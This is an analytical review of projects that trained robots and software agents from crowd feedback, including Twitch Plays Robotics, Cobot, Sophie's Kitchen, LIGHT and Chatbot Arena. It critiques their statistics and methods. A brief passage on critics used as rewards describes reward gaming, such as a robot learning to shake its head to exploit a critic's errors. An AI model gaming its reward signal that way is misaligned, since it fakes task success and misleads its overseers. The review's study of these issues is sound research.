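Mahoor and colleagues also suspected that the single command input was part of the problem. The software gave each new command a random number between −1 and +1. Viewers issued 516 different commands that month, so neighbouring numbers were only about 0.004 apart on average. "Run" and "stop" could get almost the same number, which would make it hard for a small network to respond to them differently. Related commands such as "run" and "sprint" could get very different numbers, so learning one would not help with the other.

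Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it, which they could have done by running the same system with a single command for a month. A shortage of votes might have been enough to prevent progress. The stream received 12,247 yes or no votes, an average of 24 per command, divided among more than 2,000 robots. If the stream never stopped, it showed about 89,000 runs and received roughly one vote for every seven.

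### Giving robots the meaning of a word

For the next version, the group replaced the random numbers with word embeddings from word2vec, an existing program that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts in a large body of text get similar lists. A robot that had learned to obey "stop" might therefore also obey "halt" without any training on it.

Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019), in *Word2vec to behavior*, first tested this idea without a crowd. Before a robot started moving, the software fed the 300 numbers into the robot's network one at a time. After each number, the network updated five internal values that served as its memory. The software then disconnected the word input and connected the sensors and motors, and the robot began to move with the memory values the word had produced.

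The researchers used formulas to score the robots. Robots told "forward" or "backward" scored higher the farther they moved in the right direction, while those told "stop", "cease", "suspend" or "halt" scored higher the closer they stayed to the starting point. The researchers left one of the four stop words out of training and used it as a test. For comparison, they trained other robots on the same lists with the numbers shuffled, which destroyed the similarities between words.

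Given an unfamiliar stop word, robots with the real embeddings moved less than those with shuffled ones in four of the six body designs. This suggests that they used the similarity between the words, and that the body affected how well they could. But in five of the six designs, the robots moved more under the unfamiliar stop word than under the familiar ones, so they had only partly generalised.

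Words with similar embeddings can require opposite actions. On a scale where identical words score 1, "forward" and "backward" have a similarity of 0.42, while "stop" and "suspend" score only 0.38. A robot therefore can't rely on embedding similarity alone to decide which commands call for similar actions.

The experiment also offers some support for the theory about forgetting. The software scored every robot on all five training commands before deciding which ones survived, so learning to stop could not wipe out robots that had learned to walk. With this scoring, small networks could learn three behaviours. However, the robots also had much more feedback. Each round of evolution included about 1.5 million scored runs (6,000 generations of 50 robots, each tested on five commands), and the formulas scored them without errors. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

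### 2019: from yes or no to comparisons

In the third version, viewers saw two robots at once and a question that depended on the command, such as "Which is better at moving?" They answered with one letter. The software recorded a yes for the robot they chose and a no for the other, so the yeses and noes can be read as wins and losses.

Matthews and Bongard do not explain why they switched to comparisons, but the 2015 votes suggest one advantage. If two robots both fail to jump, each gets a no, and evolution cannot use the votes to choose between them. A viewer comparing the two can still pick the one that came closer to jumping.

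Comparisons also lose some information. Viewers could not say that both robots were good or that both were useless, and a poor robot could collect wins against even worse ones. Twitch Plays Robotics counted every win the same, whereas chess ratings give more credit for beating a strong opponent.

The rule for survival was simpler than in 2017. The software deleted a robot if any other robot had both more wins and fewer losses. For example, a robot with six wins and two losses would eliminate one with one win and three losses. It would not eliminate a new robot with no wins and one loss, because the new robot has fewer losses, but a robot with one win and no losses would.

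Half the time, the software replaced the deleted robot with a random one. Otherwise, it used an altered copy of the robot that had eliminated it. Each body was a branching set of cylinders connected by hinges and mirrored to look symmetrical. An altered copy had either new angles between some of its cylinders or a change to its neural network. In 2017, the snake, the crab and several other types had fixed shapes.

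The commands entered the network as they had in the laboratory experiment. If a command had several words, the software fed in their embeddings one after another. The network still had only five internal neurons, so it could keep just a small part of the information in the 300 numbers. Matthews and Bongard hoped that evolution would favour robots that kept the useful part.

### Did the robots improve?

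There is some evidence that the third version worked better than random search, but the effect was very small. Matthews and Bongard gave each robot an age, the number of generations since the random robot that began its family line, and compared age with normalised reinforcement. If evolution was working, robots from older lines should have won more often.

Older robots tended to do better, but the correlation was only 0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that older robots always did better. Almost 60% of robots of age 1 never won a comparison, compared with about 40% of those aged 3 to 23. Many of the scores were crude because about half the robots in the analysis had received only one or two votes before the software replaced them.

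The comparison with younger robots is also an easy test, because many of the younger robots were random. The comparison doesn't show whether the population improved between May and March. Each comparison adds one win and one loss, so if all the robots improved at the same rate, their average score would stay the same. Showing early robots next to late ones would have tested for overall improvement, but Matthews and Bongard do not report doing this. Yes or no votes don't have this problem, although viewers can still become stricter or more lenient over time.

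Votes were even scarcer than in 2017. Matthews and Bongard report over two million runs, of which 28,409, or about 1.2%, received at least one vote. The total is puzzling, because one pair every 30 seconds would give only about 830,000 pairs in that time. Even if the lower figure is right, viewers voted on fewer than 4% of the pairs.

Matthews and Bongard again suspected that the robots faced too many tasks. For evidence, they looked at robots that had received at least three votes on each of ten or more commands. Most did well on a few commands and moderately or badly on the rest. The researchers interpret this as specialisation, which they would expect if learning one command interfered with learning others.

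Chance could produce some of the same pattern. If viewers chose by tossing a coin, a robot with three votes on a command would have a one in eight chance of winning all three, and the same chance of losing all three. Over ten commands, it would on average win every vote on about one command and lose every vote on about one other. Matthews and Bongard do not compare their results with random voting, so it is unclear how much the robots really specialised.

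The researchers also checked whether the embeddings led robots to behave similarly under similar commands. If viewers preferred the red robot to the blue one at both "dance" and "dancing", this counted as evidence that the robots treated the two words alike. Across all pairs of commands, the researchers found no relationship between similarity of meaning and similarity of behaviour. A relationship appeared when they kept only commands with more data, with a strongest correlation of 0.247.

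However, only one of the six largest family lines showed a significant relationship when examined separately. Body shape might explain this, since robots in the same line looked alike. But the lines also lived at different times and faced different viewers and commands, so Matthews and Bongard could not separate these causes.

They planned to reduce forgetting by sending future robots a narrower range of commands. This would also have been a useful test of their explanation.

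### After March 2020

The Vermont group does not appear to have run *Twitch Plays Robotics* again. The project's University of Vermont home page still has an invitation to start playing but no mention of a later deployment. The US government's catalogue of citizen-science projects lists the project as "Active - not recruiting volunteers".

Other projects have built on parts of the idea. *Flora robotica* (2017) describes how a European team that combined robots with living plants adapted the chatbot from the 2015 stream. A Twitch user controlled a modular robot and could ask for changes to its shape. At Vermont, Kafley's undergraduate thesis, *Twitch Plays Simulated Soft Robotics* (2022), which Bongard supervised, showed that a Twitch audience could create simulated soft robots together. Kafley left it to future work to let viewers help train the robots, for example by choosing the fitness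 function.

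## Training a model to predict the crowd's verdict

In 2015, the server for the Vermont stream sent 57,108 robot runs to Twitch, but viewers voted on only about 6,400. A critic, a model trained to predict the crowd's votes, could fill in the missing ones, and Anetsberger and Bongard hoped it would eventually spare viewers from judging every robot. They also had a more philosophical reason for training one, since in their view a robot that can predict the crowd's verdict on its actions has understood the command.

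### Understanding as prediction

Someone who knows no Finnish could look up a word in a Finnish dictionary, then keep looking up the words in each definition, and never learn what any of them mean. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect words to something other than more words. Anetsberger and Bongard proposed a partly social test of whether a robot has grounded a word. The robot hears the word and acts, and it passes if it can predict how observers who understand the word will respond.

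By this test, a robot understands "jump" if it can predict that viewers will vote no when it crawls and yes when it leaves the ground. It doesn't have to be able to jump, so the test suited the 2015 robots, which moved at random.

Mahoor and colleagues used the same ability to define safety. In their sense, a safe robot accurately predicts how people would judge an action it is considering. They imagine a household robot that breaks down a jammed door to fetch a book. Its programmers add a penalty for breaking doors. Later, somebody sends the robot for life-saving medicine, the door jams again, and the robot comes back empty-handed. Both times, the robot follows a formula that leaves out something people care about. A safe robot would predict that people would approve of breaking the door to reach the medicine.

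They add that this ability is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a robot could foresee disapproval and break the door anyway. Their definition nevertheless covers only the prediction, so a robot that broke every door would count as safe if it correctly predicted the disapproval. The claim that prediction is necessary is also debatable, since a robot too weak to break a door is no danger to it even if it can't predict disapproval. The claim is more plausible for strong robots that take open-ended commands.

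The votes also don't fully match the definition. The critics learned from viewers' answers about whether the robot had obeyed. If a robot told to fetch a book broke down a door to get it, a viewer could honestly vote that it had obeyed and still be appalled. The 2017 stream also collected 4,982 likes and dislikes, which are closer to a measure of approval, but the critics did not use them.

### Predicting votes on "jump"

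For the first test, Anetsberger and Bongard took the 2015 runs under "jump" that had at least one vote. After they removed runs that the server had cut short, 1,037 remained for the simple three-block robot and 675 for the complex four-legged one. The stream had not recorded when the robots touched the ground. But a robot's movement depended only on its formula, so the researchers could repeat the runs with a touch sensor in every body part. A sensor read 1 when its part touched the ground and 0 otherwise.

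The critic was a tiny recurrent neural network, a type that reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. For the simple robot, three sensors fed a single output, which also fed back into itself, so training adjusted only four numbers, compared with eight for the complex robot. The critic's final output, after more than 3,000 steps of sensor readings, was the predicted normalised reinforcement. The researchers trained a critic on a random half of the runs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 different splits for each robot.

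About 78% of the runs had received only "no" votes, so a simple count of errors can favour a critic that has learned nothing. Suppose that 780 of 1,000 runs have a unanimous "no" and the other 220 a unanimous "yes". A critic that always predicts "no" is wrong 220 times. A critic that recognises 60% of the successful jumps but wrongly predicts "yes" for 30% of the failures is wrong 322 times.

To avoid this, the researchers calculated

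error = (average error on unanimous-no runs + average error on all other runs) / 2.

The error on one run is half the gap between the predicted and actual scores, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the critic that always predicts "no" now has an error of (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, while the more useful critic has an error of (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35.

By Anetsberger and Bongard's formula, a critic that always predicts "no" would have an error of at most 0.5. They write that it would score 0.5 "at best", which would make 0.5 its lowest possible error instead. The critic makes no errors on the unanimous-no runs, and its average error on the others is at most 1. Split votes lower this average, because a run with one yes and one no has a score of 0, so predicting −1 gives an error of 0.5 rather than 1. If a fifth of the other runs were split evenly, the critic's total error would be 0.45. Most runs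 had only one vote, so the true figure is probably close to 0.5, but an error slightly below 0.5 would not prove that a critic had learned anything.

The researchers therefore compared the trained critics with two controls. In the permuted control, they shuffled the verdicts among the test runs, which kept the same mix of yes and no votes but broke the link between each verdict and the robot's behavior. In the random control, they left the verdicts unchanged and gave the networks random connection strengths. For both robots, the trained critics had significantly lower errors than either control (p < 0.001).

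That p-value probably overstates the certainty. The researchers' t-test assumes that the results of the 100 splits were independent, but the splits reused the same runs. The researchers could have made the p-value smaller by adding more splits, without collecting new votes. Still, the basic finding is believable, because votes and ground contact were also correlated when the researchers compared them directly, without a critic.

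It is less clear that either robot had grounded "jump". The network never received the word. It trained only on votes about jumping, with sensors that the researchers had chosen because jumping involves leaving the ground, so it only had to learn how patterns of contact related to votes. It may have learned little more than that less contact is better, and Anetsberger and Bongard acknowledge they do not know whether it found this rule or a subtler one. Comparing it with a predictor that used only the robot's total time on the ground would have helped settle this.

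A stronger test would give one critic the same movement with several different commands. If it predicted a yes for hopping under "jump" and a no for hopping under "stop", it would have to be using the command. The researchers left critics that handle more than one command to future work.

### Critics for eight bodies

The 2017 critics do not clearly meet this stronger test. They were trained on votes for both "move" and "stop", but Mahoor and colleagues combined the two commands in a way that removed the need to tell them apart.

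"Move" had the most runs with votes, probably in part because the software used it whenever viewers went three minutes without proposing a command. Most of these votes were positive. To balance the set, the researchers added runs under "stop" and reversed the sign of their scores, assuming that viewers would have voted yes on "move" for a robot that failed to stop and no for one that stopped. For each of eight body types, they prepared 100 runs with a score of +1 and 100 with a score of −1. They left out two types of branching robot that had too few positive examples.

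The critic for each body was a larger recurrent network than in 2016. At each of 100 moments in a run, it received the three coordinates of the robot's head and the average change in the robot's joint angles. As before, it did not receive the command. The researchers divided the 200 examples into 30 parts of six or seven runs each, trained on 29 parts and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

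Seven of the eight critics had significantly lower errors than the permuted control. The exception was the critic for the quadruped, a four-legged robot. The critics for the starfish and the table had the lowest errors, and Mahoor and colleagues conclude that these two robots were safer than some of the others. Here "safer" only means that a critic could predict votes on them more accurately from the same number of examples.

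Reversing the "stop" votes turned two commands into one question, whether the robot was moving, and the head coordinates are nearly enough to answer it. A rule such as "predict yes if the head travelled more than a certain distance" might do just as well as the critics, but it would not understand language. The researchers, not the critics, supplied the fact that "stop" is the opposite of "move".

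The reversal can also produce false labels. A robot that twitches on the spot might get a no under "stop" because it is not still, and a no under "move" because it is not going anywhere. Reversing the "stop" vote would wrongly label the twitching as successful movement. Training a critic on "move" votes alone and testing it on the reversed "stop" votes would have shown how well the assumption held.

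Mahoor and colleagues describe the errors as still relatively high, even with such an easy question. They suggest more training data or a different network. The votes may also have limited the critics' accuracy, since many scores of +1 or −1 came from one viewer each, and viewers may not agree on whether a wobbling robot is moving.

Mahoor and colleagues cannot have used the error formula they print. It adds up the predicted scores minus the actual scores and divides by the number of runs, without taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions would cancel out. A critic that always predicted 0 would have zero error on a balanced set. Shuffling the actual scores would also leave the total unchanged, so the permuted control could never differ from the real test. Since the researchers report differences, they probably used absolute errors and left the absolute value signs out of the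 printed formula.

The reason the starfish and the table did better is unknown. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have been surer about these robots and more often unanimous, perhaps because of how the robots moved or because no body part blocked the view. But the training set contained only runs with unanimous votes, so the share of split votes can't be the direct cause. Disagreement could still have mattered, because a run with only one vote counted as unanimous. If different viewers would have judged the snake differently, its single votes would be harder to predict.

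### Do similar words get similar verdicts?

Viewers proposed hundreds of commands, and no stream is likely to collect enough votes to train a critic for each. It would help if verdicts under one command carried over to similar ones, so that votes on "jump" also helped predict verdicts on "hop". Matthews and Bongard did not train a critic on the votes from the third stream, but they checked whether verdicts carried over in this way.

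They measured how far apart two commands were in meaning by comparing their word2vec lists. "Swim" and "swimming" had a distance of 0.13, and "crouching" and "launch" a distance of 1.12. For behaviour, they looked for cases in which the same two robots had appeared together under both commands. They paired each vote under one command with a vote under the other and calculated

behavioural distance = 1 − (pairs of votes that favour the same robot / all pairs of votes).

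If viewers favoured the same robot in three out of four pairs, the distance is 0.25. Most commands had only one vote, so the distance could only be 0 or 1.

Matthews and Bongard found no relationship between meaning and behaviour across all pairs of commands. One appeared only when they raised the minimum amount of voting data a pair needed, one step at a time from 1 to 40. Correlations were significant at many settings above 12, and the strongest, 0.247, came at 34. Even there, meaning accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how the pairs ranked on behaviour. The researchers corrected the p-values for testing many thresholds, but 0.247 is still the highest of 40 results and probably an overestimate.

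They give three possible reasons why popular commands showed more alignment, none of which they have confirmed:

- Rarely used commands have noisy measurements, so the difference is an artefact.
- Viewers favoured robots that acted alike under similar commands, and this made those commands popular.
- Viewers instinctively proposed commands that encouraged such behaviour.

The simplest explanation is noise. When each distance is based on a single pair of votes, noise can hide a real relationship that more data would reveal, whether or not popularity had any effect of its own. The researchers could test this by randomly discarding votes on popular commands until those commands had as few votes as the rare ones. If the correlation vanished, noise would be enough to explain the result, without theories about what viewers preferred.

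A more serious problem is that the behavioural distance measures viewers' verdicts rather than the robots' behaviour. Suppose the red robot always bounces and the blue robot always lies still, whatever the command. Viewers would choose red under both "dance" and "dancing", and blue under both "rest" and "resting". Because viewers know English, similar words would get similar verdicts even though neither robot had responded to a word, so a small positive correlation is to be expected. To rule this out, the group could have given some robots shuffled word lists, as it had done in its laboratory experiment.

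The correlation might still be useful for a critic. A critic's task is to predict verdicts, so it doesn't matter whether the similarity comes from the robots or the viewers. But the correlation is only 0.247, so votes on one command would be a poor substitute for votes on another.

The separate analysis of the six largest family lines, only one of which showed alignment, has the same weakness. Matthews and Bongard suggest that a very simple body might not move in enough different ways, and that a very complex one might react quite differently to two similar words. But for this analysis they set the minimum amount of data back to 1, the setting at which the full set of commands had shown no alignment. The five failures may be due more to a shortage of votes than to the robots' bodies.

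### What happens when a machine trains on the predictions

Christiano and colleagues used their critics' predictions as rewards, so predicted disapproval made an action less likely. The Vermont definition of safety lacked this step. They could also test a critic by how well the machine learned its task, instead of by the critic's error on stored votes. On most tasks, their software trained three critics and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the critics disagreed most, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

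A machine trained on a critic's predictions, however, can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. A critic trained on "move" and "stop" might give a high score to a robot that shakes its head violently without going anywhere. If few robots behave that way, the mistake has little effect on how well the critic predicts old votes. But a robot trained to raise its score may learn to shake its head.

Modern robot critics have related problems. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best critics ranked complete attempts well enough to select the good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable because they tracked how far the attempt had progressed more closely than whether the task was done. This matters when, for example, a robot puts an object in the right place and then knocks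 it out. None of the critics indicated when the camera view did not show enough to judge. The paper also describes a real-robot experiment in which learned critics gave high scores to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected.

Language-model developers have done more to test whether reward models work on unfamiliar material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test built mostly from questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. Leading models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the previous version of the test. Part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing scores 25% with four answers but 50% with the previous version's two. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

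When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, those with accuracy scores from about 50% to 68% produced similar results. Results were much worse if the reward model had been built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of questions. The researchers conclude that good training requires accuracy on such tests, but that accuracy alone is not enough. Mahoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prediction and safety.

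Reward models do worse when people want different things. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), each question has four answers in different styles, and the wording of the request makes one of them the right choice. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer than a request to explain it to teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time and among four answers 49%. Language models wrote the requests and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the material, so the test measures how well reward models follow stated preferences more than how well they handle real disagreements.

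Disagreement was an even harder problem for the Vermont critics, because they had no information about who was voting. When one viewer voted yes and another no, the best possible prediction was 0, which matched neither opinion.

Researchers can train a predictor without paying people. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained a large language model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes in each pair as the preferred one. On new pairs, the model picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models first on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then on between 7,000 and 800,000 human preferences. The forum votes improved results by more than 5% on many of the tests. Both projects had much more data than the Vermont group, and their large language models had already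 learned a great deal about language before training on votes.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be worse for training other models. They used the Reddit-trained model as a reference and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered immediately. But when the researchers used the judges to train language models to write stories, the judges that answered immediately led to better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reference model graded the stories, so readers might have ranked them differently.

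According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a reward model generalises well when its training data covers comparisons like the ones it will face and when it learns to score good answers clearly higher than bad ones. The Vermont critics' training data had little of this coverage. It included the commands "jump", "move" and "stop", but a robot told to clap would have needed new votes.

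## Online games and voting sites that teach software agents

In 2000, fifteen years before the first Vermont stream, users of a text-based online world began training a chat program named Cobot with rewards and punishments. Cobot's software recorded who gave each reward and learned a separate policy for each person, whereas the Vermont critics had no information about who was voting. Cobot's actions were lines of text, so the researchers did not have to simulate a robot or deal with delayed video.

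### Cobot's devoted trainers

Cobot operated in LambdaMOO, a world of rooms that users build and describe in words, which Pavel Curtis founded at the research laboratory Xerox PARC in 1990. Users type to talk and use verbs to act, so someone can type "comfort" to comfort another user in front of the whole room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues explain in *Cobot* that the program joined in September 1999, logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others, with simple conversation and statistics about who interacted with whom. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe it as one of the objects, human or artificial, that users interacted with most.

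On 10 May 2000, the researchers gave Cobot nine actions it could take unprompted. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room or introduce two users to each other. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a theme, such as being tired of a news story, and anyone who agrees joins in.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. A hug also counted as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but with less weight. Cobot acted only every few minutes, and the program credited any feedback to the latest action until the next one began. This method is much simpler than the Vermont colour letters, but it still made mistakes. When a user rewarded one of Cobot's ordinary replies, the program counted the reward towards whatever Cobot had last done unprompted.

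Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. In that time, 254 users gave feedback 3,171 times, so at least 95% of the actions received none. Most of these users soon lost interest. Only 15 gave feedback 50 times or more, and one of them, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times.

Isbell and colleagues gave every user a separate policy, partly because they expected a few people to do most of the training. User M would have dominated a single shared policy. Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. User M's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time. A user with no preferences would get one 22% of the time, because two of the nine actions were roll calls. If only these two users were in the room and their policies had equal weight, the chance of a roll call would be (0.99 + 0.22) / 2, or about 61%. It would fall back to 22% when User M left. In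 the logs, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards User M's preferences whenever User M was present.

Some policies also depended on the situation. One user seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. Another used to follow Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it differently there. For most users, however, the learned policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference.

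The average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty and got bored with things they had once enjoyed. They also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wanted. User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned their preferences.

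These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment still didn't measure whether people liked the result. The close match between User M's rewards and policy shows that the algorithm worked, but not that User M still enjoyed the roll calls in October, because a user who has gone quiet may be satisfied or bored. The researchers could have turned the learning off on random days and checked whether people left the room sooner.

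### What people mean by a reward

Cobot's algorithm treated each reward as feedback on something that had already happened. Thomaz and Breazeal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether people use rewards this way. In their game, Sophie's Kitchen, a player teaches a virtual robot named Sophie to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and +1. Players can't give Sophie instructions or do any of the baking themselves.

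Sophie learned by a standard method called Q-learning. For every situation s and action a, the program stores a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each action it calculates

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q(s, a)).

Here r is the player's reward, α sets how quickly the estimates change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose all the estimates are 0 and α is 0.5. Sophie puts down the flour and the player sends +1, so the estimate for putting down the flour rises to 0.5. But if the player meant "good, now get the tray", this update is wrong, because it makes the program put down the flour more often and no more likely to get the tray.

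Players could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 people in the first study rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, interprets these rewards as guidance about what to do next, which seems right because a bowl still on the shelf shows no progress on the task. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, 17 of the 18 taught Sophie the task, but their strategies made a large difference to how long it took.

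Players also gave more positive than negative rewards, even early in training, when Sophie was making most of its mistakes. In the 2015 Vermont stream, most votes were negative. This may be because Vermont viewers were asked to judge whether a robot moving at random had obeyed, while Sophie's players were trying to encourage a pupil.

Thomaz gave players a separate way to send guidance so that the reward signal would not carry two meanings. Players dragged the mouse up or down to reward or punish Sophie's last action, and right-clicked on an object to direct the agent's attention to it. In a laboratory study, players with both options taught the task in fewer attempts and with fewer failures than players who could only give rewards.

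The game then moved online, and Thomaz collected data from more than 75 people she recruited through MIT mailing lists and Craigslist. She did not pay them, because people might have played repeatedly for the money and biased the results. But enjoyment was not enough to attract players, so she added a raffle for $100 at Amazon. She also removed two objects from the kitchen, which shortened a session from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 15.

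The online study tested whether Sophie could get better guidance by showing when it was unsure. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action it rated about equally good. Players who saw this gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more such options, compared with 36% for players who did not. They gave a smaller share when Sophie had three or fewer, 79% instead of 85%. (The shares overlap because exactly three options count in both.)

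Thomaz concludes that Sophie's gaze helped players give guidance when Sophie needed it. However, Sophie also paused longer when it had more options to look at, while the other version always paused for the same time. Some of the extra guidance may have come from the longer pauses. A version that paused for just as long without looking at anything would have separated the two effects.

### Mars Escape

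In Mars Escape, another MIT game, players trained a robot by working with each other. One played an astronaut and the other a robot, and they had to finish a mission on Mars before their oxygen ran out, as Chernova explained in an invitation to players. The data were the players' actions and conversations rather than ratings, and they served as demonstrations of how two partners work together.

In *Crowdsourcing Real World Human-Robot Dialog and Teamwork through Online Multiplayer Games*, Chernova, DePalma and Breazeal (2011) report collecting thousands of interactions between online players and using them to program a physical robot, which searched for and retrieved objects with visitors to the Boston Museum of Science. The robot behaved in many of the same ways as the online players, and visitors rated it about as highly as human partners on several measures.

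Pairing two people lets the game produce good examples before the robot can do anything. But it needs two players at once, and neither sees the robot's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start, before the machine's behavior had begun to change.

### LIGHT and the price of a conversation

Facebook's role-playing game LIGHT paired each player with the language model being trained. The game was set in a medieval fantasy world that paid workers wrote, with 663 locations and 1,755 characters, according to *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). The player and the model each got a character, a backstory and a place, then took turns talking in character until each had spoken six times.

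In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the lines players typed instead of asking players to judge the model's replies. They assumed that an engaged player usually says something sensible, even in reply to nonsense, so they treated every player's line as a correct reply to the conversation up to that point. If the model's thief threatens a player's priest and the player begs for mercy, the model learns that begging is a good reply to a threat. Training on the model's own lines instead of the players' lines cut accuracy from 86% to 74%.

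For safety, the models that players met selected replies from a list instead of generating their own. The researchers had checked the list for offensive language, and a second program screened both sides of the conversation.

The game awarded stars for good acting, and the stars counted towards badges and a place on a leaderboard. To score a player's line, the game used a model to rank it among a large set of stored lines by how well each fitted the conversation. A line in the top 100 earned four stars, and one outside the top 2,000 earned one. As in the ESP Game, this scoring favours the expected answer, so a witty but unexpected line could score badly.

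By the time the researchers froze the data, 13,188 people had played. The training set contained 41,131 conversations with 230,992 lines from players, about twice as many as the researchers had from 1,052 paid workers. They trained the model in three rounds and tested whether it could pick out a person's real reply from 20 options.

| Round | Training data | Accuracy on players' conversations | Accuracy on paid workers' conversations |
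|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid workers' lines | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| 2 | The same, plus 50,982 lines from the game | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| 3 | The same, plus another 180,010 lines from the game | 87.63% | 87.72% |

The model got much better at predicting players but only slightly better at predicting paid workers, partly because the two groups talked differently. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the workers, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they talked less about farms and harvests. Data from a game are therefore most useful for a model that will talk to the same kind of people.

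Shuster and colleagues paid for advertisements to attract players but did not pay the players themselves. Each line from the game cost about a fifth as much as a line from a paid worker. The game lines were also more useful for predicting players, so reaching 80.63% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with paid data as with game data. The whole game dataset gave 85.95% accuracy, while paid data bought for the same price would have given about 77.5%.

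This comparison leaves out the cost of designing the game, running it and checking its content. A small project might never recover those costs, while a large one could spread them over millions of lines. The accuracy figures also come from players' conversations, which gives the game data an advantage. The saving would probably be much smaller on paid workers' conversations.

The researchers also tried to find out which players gave the best data. Models trained on conversations with more stars were more accurate, but this test was partly circular because the researchers had limited the test set to conversations with at least nine stars. On paid workers' conversations, which they had not selected this way, the gain was much smaller, from 86.59% to 87.11%. Low-scoring conversations were still worth keeping, since removing those with fewer than nine stars from the training data lowered accuracy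 from 87.06% to 85.38%, even on a test that favoured high scorers.

### Fun as a measure of quality

Unlike Cobot, LIGHT had what the researchers call a continue rate, the share of players who chose to start another conversation after finishing one. Because the game assigned models to conversations at random, the researchers could use this rate to compare models without asking players for their opinions.

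Between 68% and 75% of players continued, depending on the model. Adding game data to the training raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. This small gain compounds over repeated conversations. If 72% of players continue after every conversation, the average player has about 3.6 conversations (1 / (1 − 0.72)). At 73.3%, the average is about 3.7, which gives the researchers roughly 5% more data for the same advertising.

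Changes to the game could matter more than changes to the model. At first, players had only one way to continue after a conversation. When the researchers let them choose between meeting a new character, moving somewhere else and switching roles, the continue rate rose by 3.3 points.

A larger model, with 622 million parameters instead of 90 million, lowered the continue rate by 3.2 points. Paid testers found it contradicted itself and went off topic less often, but they marked 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller model. Shuster and colleagues suspect players left because they were bored. An unpaid audience may forgive a mistake that makes the game funnier, so a developer who selects models by continue rate could end up with an entertaining model that is often wrong.

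### Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena get free answers from language models and judge them in return. Researchers from several universities launched the site in May 2023 under the name LMSYS, and it later became a separate project called LMArena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had collected over three million votes by April 2025, about a hundred times the number of robot runs that received a vote in the longest Vermont stream.

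A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before using one of four buttons to choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the resulting leaderboard as a widely cited measure of language model quality.

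Visitors ask different questions and meet different pairs of models, so the site needs a way to combine their votes into one ranking. It has used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 and which also ranks sports teams. Each language model has a strength u, and

P(A beats B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

If each model's score is the logarithm of its strength, this is the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their critic. The software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes.

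Suppose A beats B in 75% of their battles, and B beats C in two thirds of theirs. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is six times as strong as C. The formula gives A a 6/7 (86%) chance of beating C, even if no visitor has compared them. This works only if one number can describe a model's quality. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, the chance depends on what visitors ask for, which a single score doesn't show.

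The site has also used Elo ratings, which change after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one vote can move the rating. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. If K is 10, it gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat.

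Visitors can also choose "both are bad," an option that viewers of the 2019 Vermont stream lacked. But the basic Bradley-Terry formula handles only wins and losses, so the site needs an extra rule for the two buttons that don't pick a winner. As with the paired robots, a ranking can't show whether the best model performs well.

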